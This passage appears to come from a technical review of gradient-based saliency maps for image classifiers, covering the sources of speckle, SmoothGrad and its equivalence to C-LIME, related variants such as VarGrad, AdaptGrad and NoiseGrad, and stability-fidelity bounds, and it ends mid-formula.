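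The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested whether this corner adds fine detail to gradient maps. They measured the detail with a quantity called expected frequency. It is the average frequency of the waves that make up the map, weighted by their power:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

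Here $\omega$ is a frequency and $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's total power at that frequency. Suppose 90% of the power lies at 2 waves per image and 10% at 50. The expected frequency is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8. If 30% of the power lies at the higher frequency, the expected frequency rises to 16.4. Before the calculation, they replaced the derivatives with values based on rank so that a few very large derivatives would not dominate. The measure detects speckle but not background brightness, since a smooth bright area in the wrong place has a low expected frequency.

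For the experiment, they replaced the ReLU with a function called SoftPlus, whose sharpness they could adjust:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

This β is unrelated to the one in residual networks. As β increases, the curve approaches the ReLU. With β = 0.9, the curve bends very gradually, and its slope rises from 0.29 at z = −1 to 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.71 at z = 1.

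A formula from Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, explains why a softer corner should steady the gradient. For a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where H is the activation function,

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \;\le\; \max|H''|\;\lVert w \rVert^2\;\lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The left side measures how much the gradient changes between two inputs, and $H''$ is the rate at which the slope of the activation function changes. For SoftPlus, that rate is at most β/4. For the ReLU, it is unbounded at the corner, so the formula gives no limit on how much the gradient can change.

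Mehrpanah and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks of three to five layers on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (photographs from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes) at two image sizes. In each of these four cases, they kept the architecture and training settings fixed, varied β, and did ten training runs from different random starting weights. On average, expected frequency rose with β in all four cases. For the raw gradients of Imagenette networks, it was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with β = 0.9, in units that are useful only for comparison.

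Because so little else varied, this is good evidence that the activation function affects speckle. However, the researchers stopped training at a modest accuracy of 60% on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Fashion MNIST so that they could compare the networks at similar accuracy. When they let training on Imagenette continue until accuracy levelled off, the smoother networks ended up less accurate and the trend in the maps became less clear. In a vision transformer the order was reversed, with 0.239 for ReLU and 0.248 for the smoother GELU.

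They also explain how fluctuation could produce speckle. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Roughly, if the derivative changes sharply with a pixel's value, two neighbours with slightly different values can receive very different derivatives. Their theorem connects sharp changes in the network's function with high frequencies in its gradient map. The proof replaces the trained network with a simpler mathematical model, called a kernel, and they advise caution where that model behaves differently from real networks.

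Batch normalisation strongly increased the high frequencies. This fits an observation by Balduzzi and colleagues that, in very deep plain networks without batch normalisation, most units were always active or always inactive, so they rarely switched as the input changed. With batch normalisation, most units were active for about half the inputs.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth made little difference to the noise in gradient maps and that skip connections had only a slight effect. These results are harder to reconcile with shattered gradients. If shattering were the main source of speckle, deeper networks should have noisier maps and skip connections should make the maps considerably cleaner. But their networks were much shallower than the 24-layer and 50-layer ones in which shattering was so visible, so the question remains open for deep networks.

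### Networks that do respond to scattered pixels

Smilkov and colleagues listed a simpler possibility, that noisy maps accurately describe networks whose decisions depend on scattered pixels. As measures of sensitivity, the maps are accurate almost by definition, because the derivatives are correct whether they come from pooling, a sharp corner or an irrelevant patch.

Adversarial examples show that this sensitivity can have large effects. An attacker can change every input value by a small amount ε, in the direction that raises the score of a wrong class. To a first approximation, that score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. If an image has 120,000 input values between 0 and 1, and every derivative has a size of 0.01, then changing each value by 1/255 (one step on the usual brightness scale) raises the score by about 4.7. If the signs of the changes are random instead,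 as in ordinary camera noise, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.014.

Some evidence supports the stronger claim that the scattered pixels helped to produce the classification. Kim and colleagues cite studies suggesting that ordinary classifiers learn many features that correlate only weakly with the class. Such features can improve accuracy even if they mean nothing to a viewer. Mehrpanah and colleagues interpret the fine detail in a map as a sign that the network relies on fine detail in the image. Their smoother networks were less accurate, which is consistent with this interpretation.

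There is also evidence against it. In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing background activations had less effect than removing object activations. In the reflex camera photograph, blacking out most of the brightest areas of the map slightly raised the probability of "reflex camera". Part of the gradient of a class score may also be common to all classes, and that part would not affect the decision.

### Cleaner maps through training

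If speckle reflects real sensitivity, a network with less of that sensitivity should have a cleaner map. Adversarial training is a way to test this. Each training step finds the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. Kim et al. and Bhusal et al. both cite earlier studies in which networks trained this way had cleaner or sparser gradient maps. The formula for the map is the same, so the difference must come from the network.

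On each of three datasets, Bhusal and colleagues compared a network with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with both adversarial training and feature-map smoothing. Feature-map smoothing blurs the output of an early layer, remixes the result using learned weights, and adds it to the unblurred output. The table gives the results for raw gradient maps. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels are equally bright and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the brightness. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the class scores, and lower values are better.

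| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
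| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the two datasets of small images, but barely sparser on Imagenette, where the attacks used in training were far weaker. Sparsity is an imperfect measure of noise because it ignores position, so a map with a few isolated bright pixels scattered over the background would score well. Adversarial training also made the maps change less when the researchers added random noise to the photograph, and smoothing reduced the change further. However, output instability got worse with adversarial training. Bhusal and colleagues write that smoothing restores output stability, but in every case it remained worse than with ordinary training.

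Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 10 percentage points for the small images and by more than 25 for Imagenette. This drop fits the idea that ordinary networks gain accuracy from features that an attacker can easily disturb. It does not prove it, because adversarial training is also a harder task and may leave less capacity for other features.

The researchers also removed pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell, where a higher score means a more faithful map. Raw gradients scored similarly under ordinary and adversarial training: 0.22 and 0.21 on Fashion MNIST, 0.20 and 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and 0.13 for both on Imagenette. By this test, the noisier maps were about as faithful to their networks as the cleaner ones. The comparison is rough, since some networks may be more sensitive to missing pixels than others.

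It is less clear whether training with random noise also helps. Smilkov and colleagues found that it made maps look cleaner for both an MNIST digit classifier and a large photograph classifier. Mehrpanah and colleagues found a negligible effect on the high frequencies but did not publish the results. These findings may not conflict, because Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, while Mehrpanah and colleagues measured frequencies.

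### What 65 people preferred

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision to rate raw gradient maps. Each participant saw maps from all three versions of the network for 20 images, ten from Fashion MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, without knowing which version had produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. They also compared the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible one.

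| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants often described the maps from ordinary training as too noisy, and those from adversarial training as sharper but incomplete. They clearly preferred cleaner maps, but they could not check which pixels a network had used, so their ratings don't measure how faithful the maps were. Across the two datasets combined, participants trusted the ordinary networks least, even though these were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others on unaltered images in each dataset. The other networks resisted attacks better, but the maps did not show this directly. A map that increases trust in the less accurate network could mislead someone choosing between networks.

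### Which explanations can be true together

The mechanisms behind the first three explanations can all operate in the same network. Max-pooling and ReLUs divide the network's function into pieces with different gradients, so the derivatives fluctuate. Background features pass through the same layers and receive derivatives too. All of these derivatives correctly describe the network's sensitivity, so the three explanations are compatible with the weaker form of the fourth. The disagreement is over whether the scattered pixels helped to produce the classification. This probably varies by network and photograph, and it cannot be determined from the raw map alone.

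Each explanation for the noise suggests a different way to remove it, and the resulting maps do not all describe the same thing.

| Suspected cause | Remedy | What the cleaner map describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating derivatives | Average the gradient over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | Average sensitivity around the photograph |
| Irrelevant features | Block weak units in the backward pass (RectGrad) | A modified signal that is no longer a gradient |
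| Pooling and strides | Filter out high frequencies (FORGrad) | Sensitivity to broad changes in the image |
| Pooling or the ReLU corner | Train a network with average-pooling or a smoother activation function | Sensitivity of a different network |
| Real sensitivity to scattered pixels | Adversarial training | Sensitivity of a different network |

Retraining may be worthwhile for someone who is still designing a classifier and can accept some loss of accuracy. It does not help explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made, because the clean map would describe the retrained classifier instead. The raw map is better for finding where the existing classifier is vulnerable to attack, since filtering or averaging can remove the fine detail that an attacker would use.

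## What does SmoothGrad compute when it averages over noisy copies?

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input, and this average has an exact meaning that helps explain why the maps look cleaner and what they leave out.

### The procedure

For a photograph with 120,000 input values, SmoothGrad works as follows:

1. Choose a class (usually the network's answer for the original photograph), a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
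2. Draw 120,000 independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add one to each input value.
3. Run the network on this noisy copy and compute the gradient of the chosen class score, even if the network would now give a different answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new noise until there are n gradients.
5. Average the n derivatives for each input value, keeping their signs.
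6. Turn the averages into a picture as for a raw map, for example by taking absolute values and capping the brightest pixels.

Smilkov and colleagues write steps 2 to 5 as

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy i. If an input value has the derivatives 3, −2 and 2 in three copies, its average is 1.

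The same procedure works with other heatmap methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) define SmoothGrad as the average of any chosen explanation over noisy copies of the input. Smilkov and colleagues applied it to integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and both kinds of map looked more coherent.

### The gradient of a smoothed function

Let f be the class score. The smoothed function is the average score over all possible noise around the input:

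$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

Suppose we brighten one pixel of the original photograph by a tiny amount. The same pixel then brightens by the same amount in every noisy copy, so the average score changes by the average of the changes in the copies. In symbols,

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right side by averaging the gradients at n noisy copies of the photograph. A SmoothGrad map therefore estimates the raw gradient map of a different function, $f_\sigma$.

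Sarpong and Commey state the identity for functions whose gradient does not grow too fast. The function must also have no jumps. A ReLU network meets both conditions, and its corners don't affect the average because a random copy almost never lands exactly on one. The identity fails for a staircase function because its slope is zero on every step, so the averaged derivative is zero even though the smoothed staircase rises steadily.

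### A ripple that averaging removes

A function of one input shows how much the gradient can change:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(300x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 3\cos(300x)$$

The function stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$, so the two would be hard to tell apart on a graph. But its derivative oscillates between −2 and 4, completing a full cycle every time x changes by 0.021.

Averaging a cosine over Gaussian noise gives a smaller cosine with the same frequency, so

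$$f_\sigma'(x) = 1 + 3\,e^{-(300\sigma)^2/2}\cos(300x)$$

With σ = 0.01, the exponential factor is $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011, so the swing around 1 shrinks from ±3 to about ±0.03. With half as much noise, σ = 0.005, the swing would still be almost ±1.

These figures assume infinitely many copies. The derivatives at individual copies have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so an average over 50 copies has a typical sampling error of $2.1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.3, and would usually fall between 0.7 and 1.3. Almost all of the remaining error is sampling error, and reducing it to the size of the remaining ripple would take about 4,000 copies.

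### Why a blur can make the map sharper

SmoothGrad averages the derivative with respect to each pixel over noisy copies of the image, so it can remove speckle and keep an edge. Blurring a picture softens edges because it mixes each pixel with its neighbours.

Suppose a class score is the sum of contributions from a row of six pixels, where $x$ is a pixel's value. The three object pixels each contribute $x + 0.01\sin(300x)$, and the three background pixels each contribute only the ripple, $0.01\sin(300x)$.

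| Pixel | Value | Raw derivative | Averaged derivative (σ = 0.01, unlimited copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.50 | 3.10 | 1.02 |
| Object | 0.51 | −0.77 | 0.98 |
| Object | 0.52 | 2.41 | 1.02 |
| Background | 0.20 | −2.86 | −0.03 |
| Background | 0.21 | 2.96 | 0.03 |
| Background | 0.22 | −3.00 | −0.03 |

When the maps are shown in absolute value, the raw map makes the background look brighter than the object. The averaged map has a clear edge between the third and fourth pixels. Blurring the raw map instead, by replacing each value with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, would give −0.41 just inside the edge and 0.84 just outside it. With 50 copies, the sampling error of 0.3 would leave some speckle in the averaged map, but the object would usually still stand out.

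SmoothGrad removes only speckle that changes from copy to copy. For the linear classifier with scattered weights described earlier, the SmoothGrad map is identical to the raw map and looks like static. The frequency filter FORGrad, by contrast, would remove the fine detail from such a map.

The ripple in the example is also part of the function. Raising the second background pixel from 0.21 to 0.215 increases the score by about 0.008, but the averaged derivative predicts an increase of only 0.0002. If 10,000 pixels each added 0.008, the score would rise by about 80. If a network's decision depended only on the ripple, its SmoothGrad map would be almost blank. Smilkov and colleagues describe the fluctuations they averaged away as "essentially meaningless", but the average is not evidence for this, because averaging removes a ripple whether or not the network uses it.

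### A straight line through the noisy copies

The same average can be computed without any derivatives. For one input value, let p(ε) be the density of the noise. The slope of this density is $-\varepsilon\,p(\varepsilon)/\sigma^2$, so integration by parts gives

$$\int f'(x+\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

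This is Stein's lemma. For an image, it reads

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]}{\sigma^2}$$

The right side uses only the network's scores. For each pixel, it weights the score of every copy by the noise added to that pixel. If copies in which the noise made the pixel brighter tend to have higher scores, the result is positive. With $f(x) = x^2$, for example, the average of $(x+\varepsilon)^2\varepsilon$ is $2x\sigma^2$, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the correct slope, $2x$.

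Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) use the lemma to connect SmoothGrad with LIME in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. LIME explains a prediction by altering the input many times, recording the model's outputs and fitting a simple model to them, such as a weighted sum of the features. The simple model's weights are the explanation. The paper studies C-LIME, a simplified version for continuous features that draws the altered inputs from a Gaussian distribution around the original and fits a linear function by least squares.

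In one dimension, the slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. The variance of the noisy inputs is σ², and their covariance with the output is $\mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)\varepsilon]$. Dividing one by the other gives the right side of Stein's lemma, so the slope equals the SmoothGrad average. With independent noise on every input, the same holds for each weight in a linear fit to many inputs. Agarwal and colleagues prove it for correlated noise too:

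$$\text{SmoothGrad} = \text{C-LIME} = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

Here a is a noisy copy of the input, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. In expectation, a SmoothGrad map thus gives the weights of the linear function that best fits the class score across the distribution of noisy copies, whereas the raw gradient gives the weights of the best linear fit in an infinitely small neighbourhood of the input.

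The theorem is stated for "any function", but a staircase is an exception. A line fitted to noisy points on a staircase slopes upwards, while the averaged derivative is zero. This affects decision trees, whose output is a staircase, but not ReLU networks.

The equality also does not hold for standard LIME. Unlike C-LIME, it can divide each feature into ranges, gives more weight to altered inputs near the original, and may limit the number of features in the explanation.

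Agarwal and colleagues tested the equality on small networks with two hidden layers of ten units. One predicted bankruptcy from 15 features of Polish companies, another predicted purchases from 11 features of online shopping sessions, and a third classified artificial data with two features. The two explanations became more similar as the number of copies grew, and were nearly the same at about 100.

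For an image with 120,000 input values, the line fit has 120,001 unknowns, so a unique least-squares fit needs at least 120,001 copies. SmoothGrad can produce a usable estimate from 50 because each backward pass computes all 120,000 derivatives. Agarwal and colleagues proved bounds on how many copies are sufficient for each method. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME.

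In the ripple example, with one input and 50 copies, the slope of a fitted line has a typical error of 0.1, compared with 0.3 for SmoothGrad, because the ripple dominates the derivatives but hardly affects the scores. If the score is the sum of ten such terms, one per input, the fitted line has the larger error because the ripples from the other nine inputs disturb each slope, while SmoothGrad's error for each input stays at 0.3.

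### Why a Taylor expansion fails for ReLU networks

Seo and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, try to express the average through derivatives at the original input. In one dimension, the expansion is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f'(x+\varepsilon)\right] = f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

The even derivatives drop out because they are multiplied by odd powers of the noise, which average to zero. Seo and colleagues cautiously conjecture that higher derivatives are connected with reasonable explanations, which would explain why smoothed maps look better.

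The expansion requires a function with derivatives of every order. The ripple has them, and the series converges to the right answer, but slowly. With σ = 0.01, the successive terms multiply the ripple by 1, −4.5, 10.1, −15.2 and so on. The first two terms alone give a reversed swing of ±10.5, and it takes about 15 terms to get close to the true value of ±0.03.

The expansion fails completely in a ReLU network. Each linear piece has a constant gradient, so all higher derivatives inside it are zero and the series reduces to $f'(x)$, which would make SmoothGrad equal to the raw gradient. But for the network $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), the raw derivatives are 0 and the average with σ = 1 is 0.24. Seo and colleagues concede in a footnote that networks are differentiable only in pieces. This matters because the entire difference between SmoothGrad and the raw gradient comes from noisy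 copies that land on other pieces.

A formula that does work for ReLU networks adds up the gradients of the linear pieces, each weighted by the probability that a noisy copy lands there:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \sum_k \Pr(x + \varepsilon \text{ lands in piece } k)\cdot \nabla f_k$$

where $\nabla f_k$ is the constant gradient of piece k. In the earlier network $S = 3\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2) + 4\max(0, x_2 - 3)$, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ jumps from −3 to +1 at $x_2 = 3$. At (2, 2.9) with σ = 0.1, about 16% of the copies land beyond the seam, so the average is −3 + 4 × 0.16, or about −2.4. At (2, 3.1), about 84% do, and the average is about 0.4. The jump has become a slope, which also makes the map more stable.

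### How much noise?

Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level as a share of the range between the smallest and largest input values, $\sigma/(x_{max} - x_{min})$. They compared several levels on five photographs of gazelles and judged by eye that 10% to 20% best balanced a sharp map against the structure of the original image. These levels generally worked well for their network, Inception v3, but the best level differed between images. They also found that smoothing helped most when the object stood against a uniform background, but did not establish why.

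Noise given as a percentage of the pixel range is ambiguous, because the range can be taken from the individual photograph or from all possible pixel values. If a foggy photograph contains only values from 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, 15% noise means σ = 0.03 by the first reading and 0.15 by the second. A published map is easier to reproduce if its description includes σ and the pixel scale.

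By the formula for the ripple, noise with σ = 0.15 reduces any ripple in the response to a single pixel to 1% or less of its original size if the ripple completes a full cycle within about 0.31 of the range from black to white. It halves a ripple whose cycle spans 0.8 of that range. So the recommended noise removes much more than fluctuations too fine to see.

The noise also moves practically every copy far from the original image. With 120,000 input values and σ = 0.15, the distance is about $0.15 \times \sqrt{120{,}000} = 52$, and it varies by only about 0.1 from copy to copy. A unit that sums many pixels cancels much of the noise, so the network may react less strongly than this distance suggests, but the averaged gradient still describes a broad neighbourhood of the image.

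In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2022) found that 10% to 20% noise is enough to push images across the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, and to reduce accuracy significantly. A SmoothGrad map for "gazelle" can therefore include gradients from copies that the network no longer classifies as gazelles. Bykov and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why SmoothGrad works. The class output changes most steeply near the boundary, so copies that reach it would contribute a stronger signal.

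This hypothesis competes with the explanation that SmoothGrad only averages out tiny fluctuations. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated those fluctuations with noise of 0.01. If they were the only problem, noise of about that size should clean up the map, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the recommended levels are 10 to 20 times as large. This indirectly supports Bykov and colleagues' hypothesis. Coarser fluctuations would also explain the need for more noise, and so would saturation, because larger noise is more likely to move a copy out of a flat region.

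### How many copies?

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. Zhou, Wang and colleagues likewise report that the map of a dog photograph settled at around 50 to 70 copies (*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, 2024). But a viewer can easily miss slow improvement. In the ripple example, the sampling error falls only from 0.30 to 0.21 between 50 and 100 copies.

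Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a number of copies that is always sufficient. If a derivative always lies between a and b, the average is within t of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ when

$$n \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

In the ripple example, the derivative ranges from −2 to 4. This formula requires 738 copies to keep the error to at most 0.3 with 95% probability, although about 190 would be enough in practice. Guaranteeing this for all 120,000 values of a photograph at once would require about 3,100 copies.

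For a real network, nobody knows the range of the derivatives in advance. The available bounds multiply the sizes of the weight matrices in all layers, so they can become very large in deep networks. Binder and colleagues show that the range does not depend on the size of the weights for one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but this does not help with gradients. A more practical approach is to estimate the error from the copies, by dividing the standard deviation of each pixel's n derivatives by $\sqrt{n}$. Computing a second map with new noise is another simple check.

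Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer copies for their small tabular networks than their bounds required. They needed even fewer at lower noise levels, as expected, because the copies and their gradients are then more alike. The explanations converged more slowly for a less accurate version of the bankruptcy network.

The computation SmoothGrad requires grows in proportion to n, the number of copies. With 50 copies, a map takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, though a program can process many copies in parallel. If SmoothGrad is combined with integrated gradients, 50 copies with 50 gradients each require 2,500 backward passes for one photograph.

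The original settings have remained in use. Seo and colleagues used 50 copies in 2018 with σ = 0.025, and Zhou and colleagues used 50 copies and 20% noise in 2024, citing Smilkov and colleagues. Researchers also use SmoothGrad to check results from other methods. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) study agents that play computer games and agents that control simulated bodies. They rely mainly on LRP and repeat their key results with raw gradients, SmoothGrad and a method that alters the input. The values that Smilkov and colleagues chose for Inception v3 are a starting point for such uses, but there is no particular reason to expect them to suit a different kind of network or input.

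### Absolute values, squares and variances

Some versions of SmoothGrad take the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. The result no longer equals the gradient of the smoothed function, because the average of absolute values generally differs from the absolute value of the average. Sarpong and Commey use this formula for SmoothGrad and acknowledge that it does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. Taking absolute values after averaging, for display, loses only the sign.

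SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the derivatives. VarGrad, which Adebayo and colleagues define alongside SmoothGrad, uses the variance of the derivatives across the noisy copies. For a derivative g, the three quantities are related by

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[g]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

SmoothGrad-Squared is thus the square of the SmoothGrad value plus the VarGrad value. It adds back the fluctuation that SmoothGrad removes, and VarGrad keeps nothing else. The object and background pixels from the row of six show how much this matters:

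| Quantity (σ = 0.01, unlimited copies) | Object pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 1 | about 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| VarGrad | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Only SmoothGrad separates the object clearly from the background here. But averaging can also hide a pixel that matters, because positive and negative gradients cancel. The function $f(x) = |x|$, which a network can build from two ReLUs, rises as x moves away from 0 in either direction. At x = 0, half the noisy copies have a derivative of 1 and the other half −1, so SmoothGrad gives 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give 1.

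Seo and colleagues describe VarGrad as independent of the gradient. For example, adding a linear function to the class score shifts a pixel's derivative by the same amount in every noisy copy, so the variance stays the same no matter how strongly the network now responds to that pixel. For a linear classifier, VarGrad is zero everywhere. Sarpong and Commey call both SmoothGrad and VarGrad estimators of the gradient of a smoothed model, but the linear case shows that VarGrad can't be one. Elsewhere, they describe VarGrad more accurately as a map of where the gradient is unstable.

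### AdaptGrad and NoiseGrad

Gaussian noise can push a pixel beyond the valid range, making it darker than black or brighter than white. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 50 copies and 20% noise. Every photograph was affected, and 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were out of range. The network was not trained on such values, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles real photographs.

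Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each input value its own noise level, based on its distance to the nearer end of the range:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min\left(x_i - x_{min},\; x_{max} - x_i\right)}{\sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)}$$

Here $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for Gaussian probabilities, and c is a confidence level. With the recommended c = 0.95, the denominator is about 2.24, so each value has at most a 2.5% chance of leaving the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, AdaptGrad adds noise with σ = 0.22 to a mid-grey value of 0.5 and σ = 0.045 to a value of 0.9. It adds none to a value of exactly 0 or 1, so for a pure white digit on a pure black background it would return the raw gradient.

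Zhou and colleagues attribute the speckle that remains after averaging many copies to the out-of-range values. That is plausible for some of the speckle, but they define this "inherent noise" as the probability of leaving the range, which does not measure speckle. Sampling error would also leave speckle, as would regular patterns from strides, which can be the same in every copy.

NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of the photograph. It multiplies each weight by a random number with a mean of 1, computes a gradient, and averages the gradients over many altered networks. Bykov and colleagues increase the noise until the network loses about 5% of its advantage over guessing. For example, a classifier with ten equally common classes and 92% accuracy has an advantage of 82 percentage points, so its target accuracy would be about 88%. Bykov and colleagues found ten altered networks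 sufficient. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the photograph, each at half its usual level. With ten altered networks and ten noisy photographs for each, it computes 100 gradients.

NoiseGrad avoids out-of-range pixels because it computes every gradient at the original photograph. But its map shows the average sensitivity of a group of slightly less accurate networks, not that of the network that made the classification.

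## What does smoothing gain in stability, and what does it lose?

Two networks trained on different photographs can agree on nearly every answer and still produce very different raw gradient maps. Suppose one network has learned the rippled line from the previous section, $x + 0.01\sin(300x)$, and another the same line with the ripple reversed, $x - 0.01\sin(300x)$. At x = 0.5 their outputs differ by only 0.014, but their derivatives are 3.10 and −1.10. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 gives 1.02 and 0.98. The two maps now nearly agree, but the first network's value is about 2.1 below its actual derivative.

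Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study the trade-off between stability and fidelity when maps are smoothed. They define stability as agreement between maps from networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data, and fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map.

### Networks trained on separate halves of the data

Ye and Farnia randomly split a training set into two parts, trained a network on each, and computed maps from both networks for the same test images. They used a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with 500,000 photographs in each ImageNet part. As σ increased, the average distance between the two networks' maps fell steadily on both datasets, but the distance between each smoothed map and the same network's raw map rose steadily.

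Distance is an imperfect measure of agreement because it depends on the size of the derivatives. If both maps become ten times fainter, the distance between them falls to a tenth, even though every pixel keeps its rank. Ye and Farnia therefore also report two more useful measures, structural similarity and overlap, for 512 ImageNet photographs with 15% noise and 100 copies. Structural similarity compares local patterns in two maps and is 1 if the maps are identical. Overlap takes the 500 brightest pixels in each map and divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one.

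| Difference between the two networks | Similarity, raw | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, raw | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs (both ResNet-50) | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training procedure (both ResNet-50) | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet-34 and ResNet-50) | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| Architecture (ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer) | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
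| Architecture (Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T) | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

In the first row, an overlap of 0.061 means the raw maps share about 57 of their 500 brightest pixels. The smoothed maps share about 109. Two random choices of 500 pixels from a 224-by-224 image would share about five. Smoothing nearly doubles the agreement, but almost four fifths of the brightest pixels still differ between two networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training data.

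Smoothing also increased the overlap for integrated gradients and Grad-CAM in every comparison, but it sometimes lowered structural similarity. For Grad-CAM, structural similarity fell from 0.872 to 0.846 when the training photographs differed. Ye and Farnia explain that smoothing occasionally changes one of the two maps a lot and the other very little.

### What the bounds prove

Ye and Farnia also derive mathematical limits on both quantities. They define the stability error through two training sets that differ in a single example. It is the largest amount by which that one replacement can change a map's expected distance from the average map over all possible training sets. For SmoothGrad, they prove

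$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}} \;\le\; B\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta c}}$$

B, the limit for the raw gradient, shrinks as the training set grows and increases with the number of training steps. K depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices, c sets the size of the training steps, and β limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change as the weights change.

The theorem gives a slower decline than the factor of 1/σ described in the paper's introduction. Doubling σ lowers the limit by 29% if βc = 1 and by only 7% if βc = 9, whereas a factor of 1/σ would lower it by 50%. SmoothGrad's limit is lower than the raw gradient's only when σ exceeds K. Even then, SmoothGrad's error may not be lower, since the raw gradient's actual error might be far below B.

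The second bound concerns the fidelity error, the expected distance between the smoothed map and the raw map in the worst case:

$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}} \;\le\; \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

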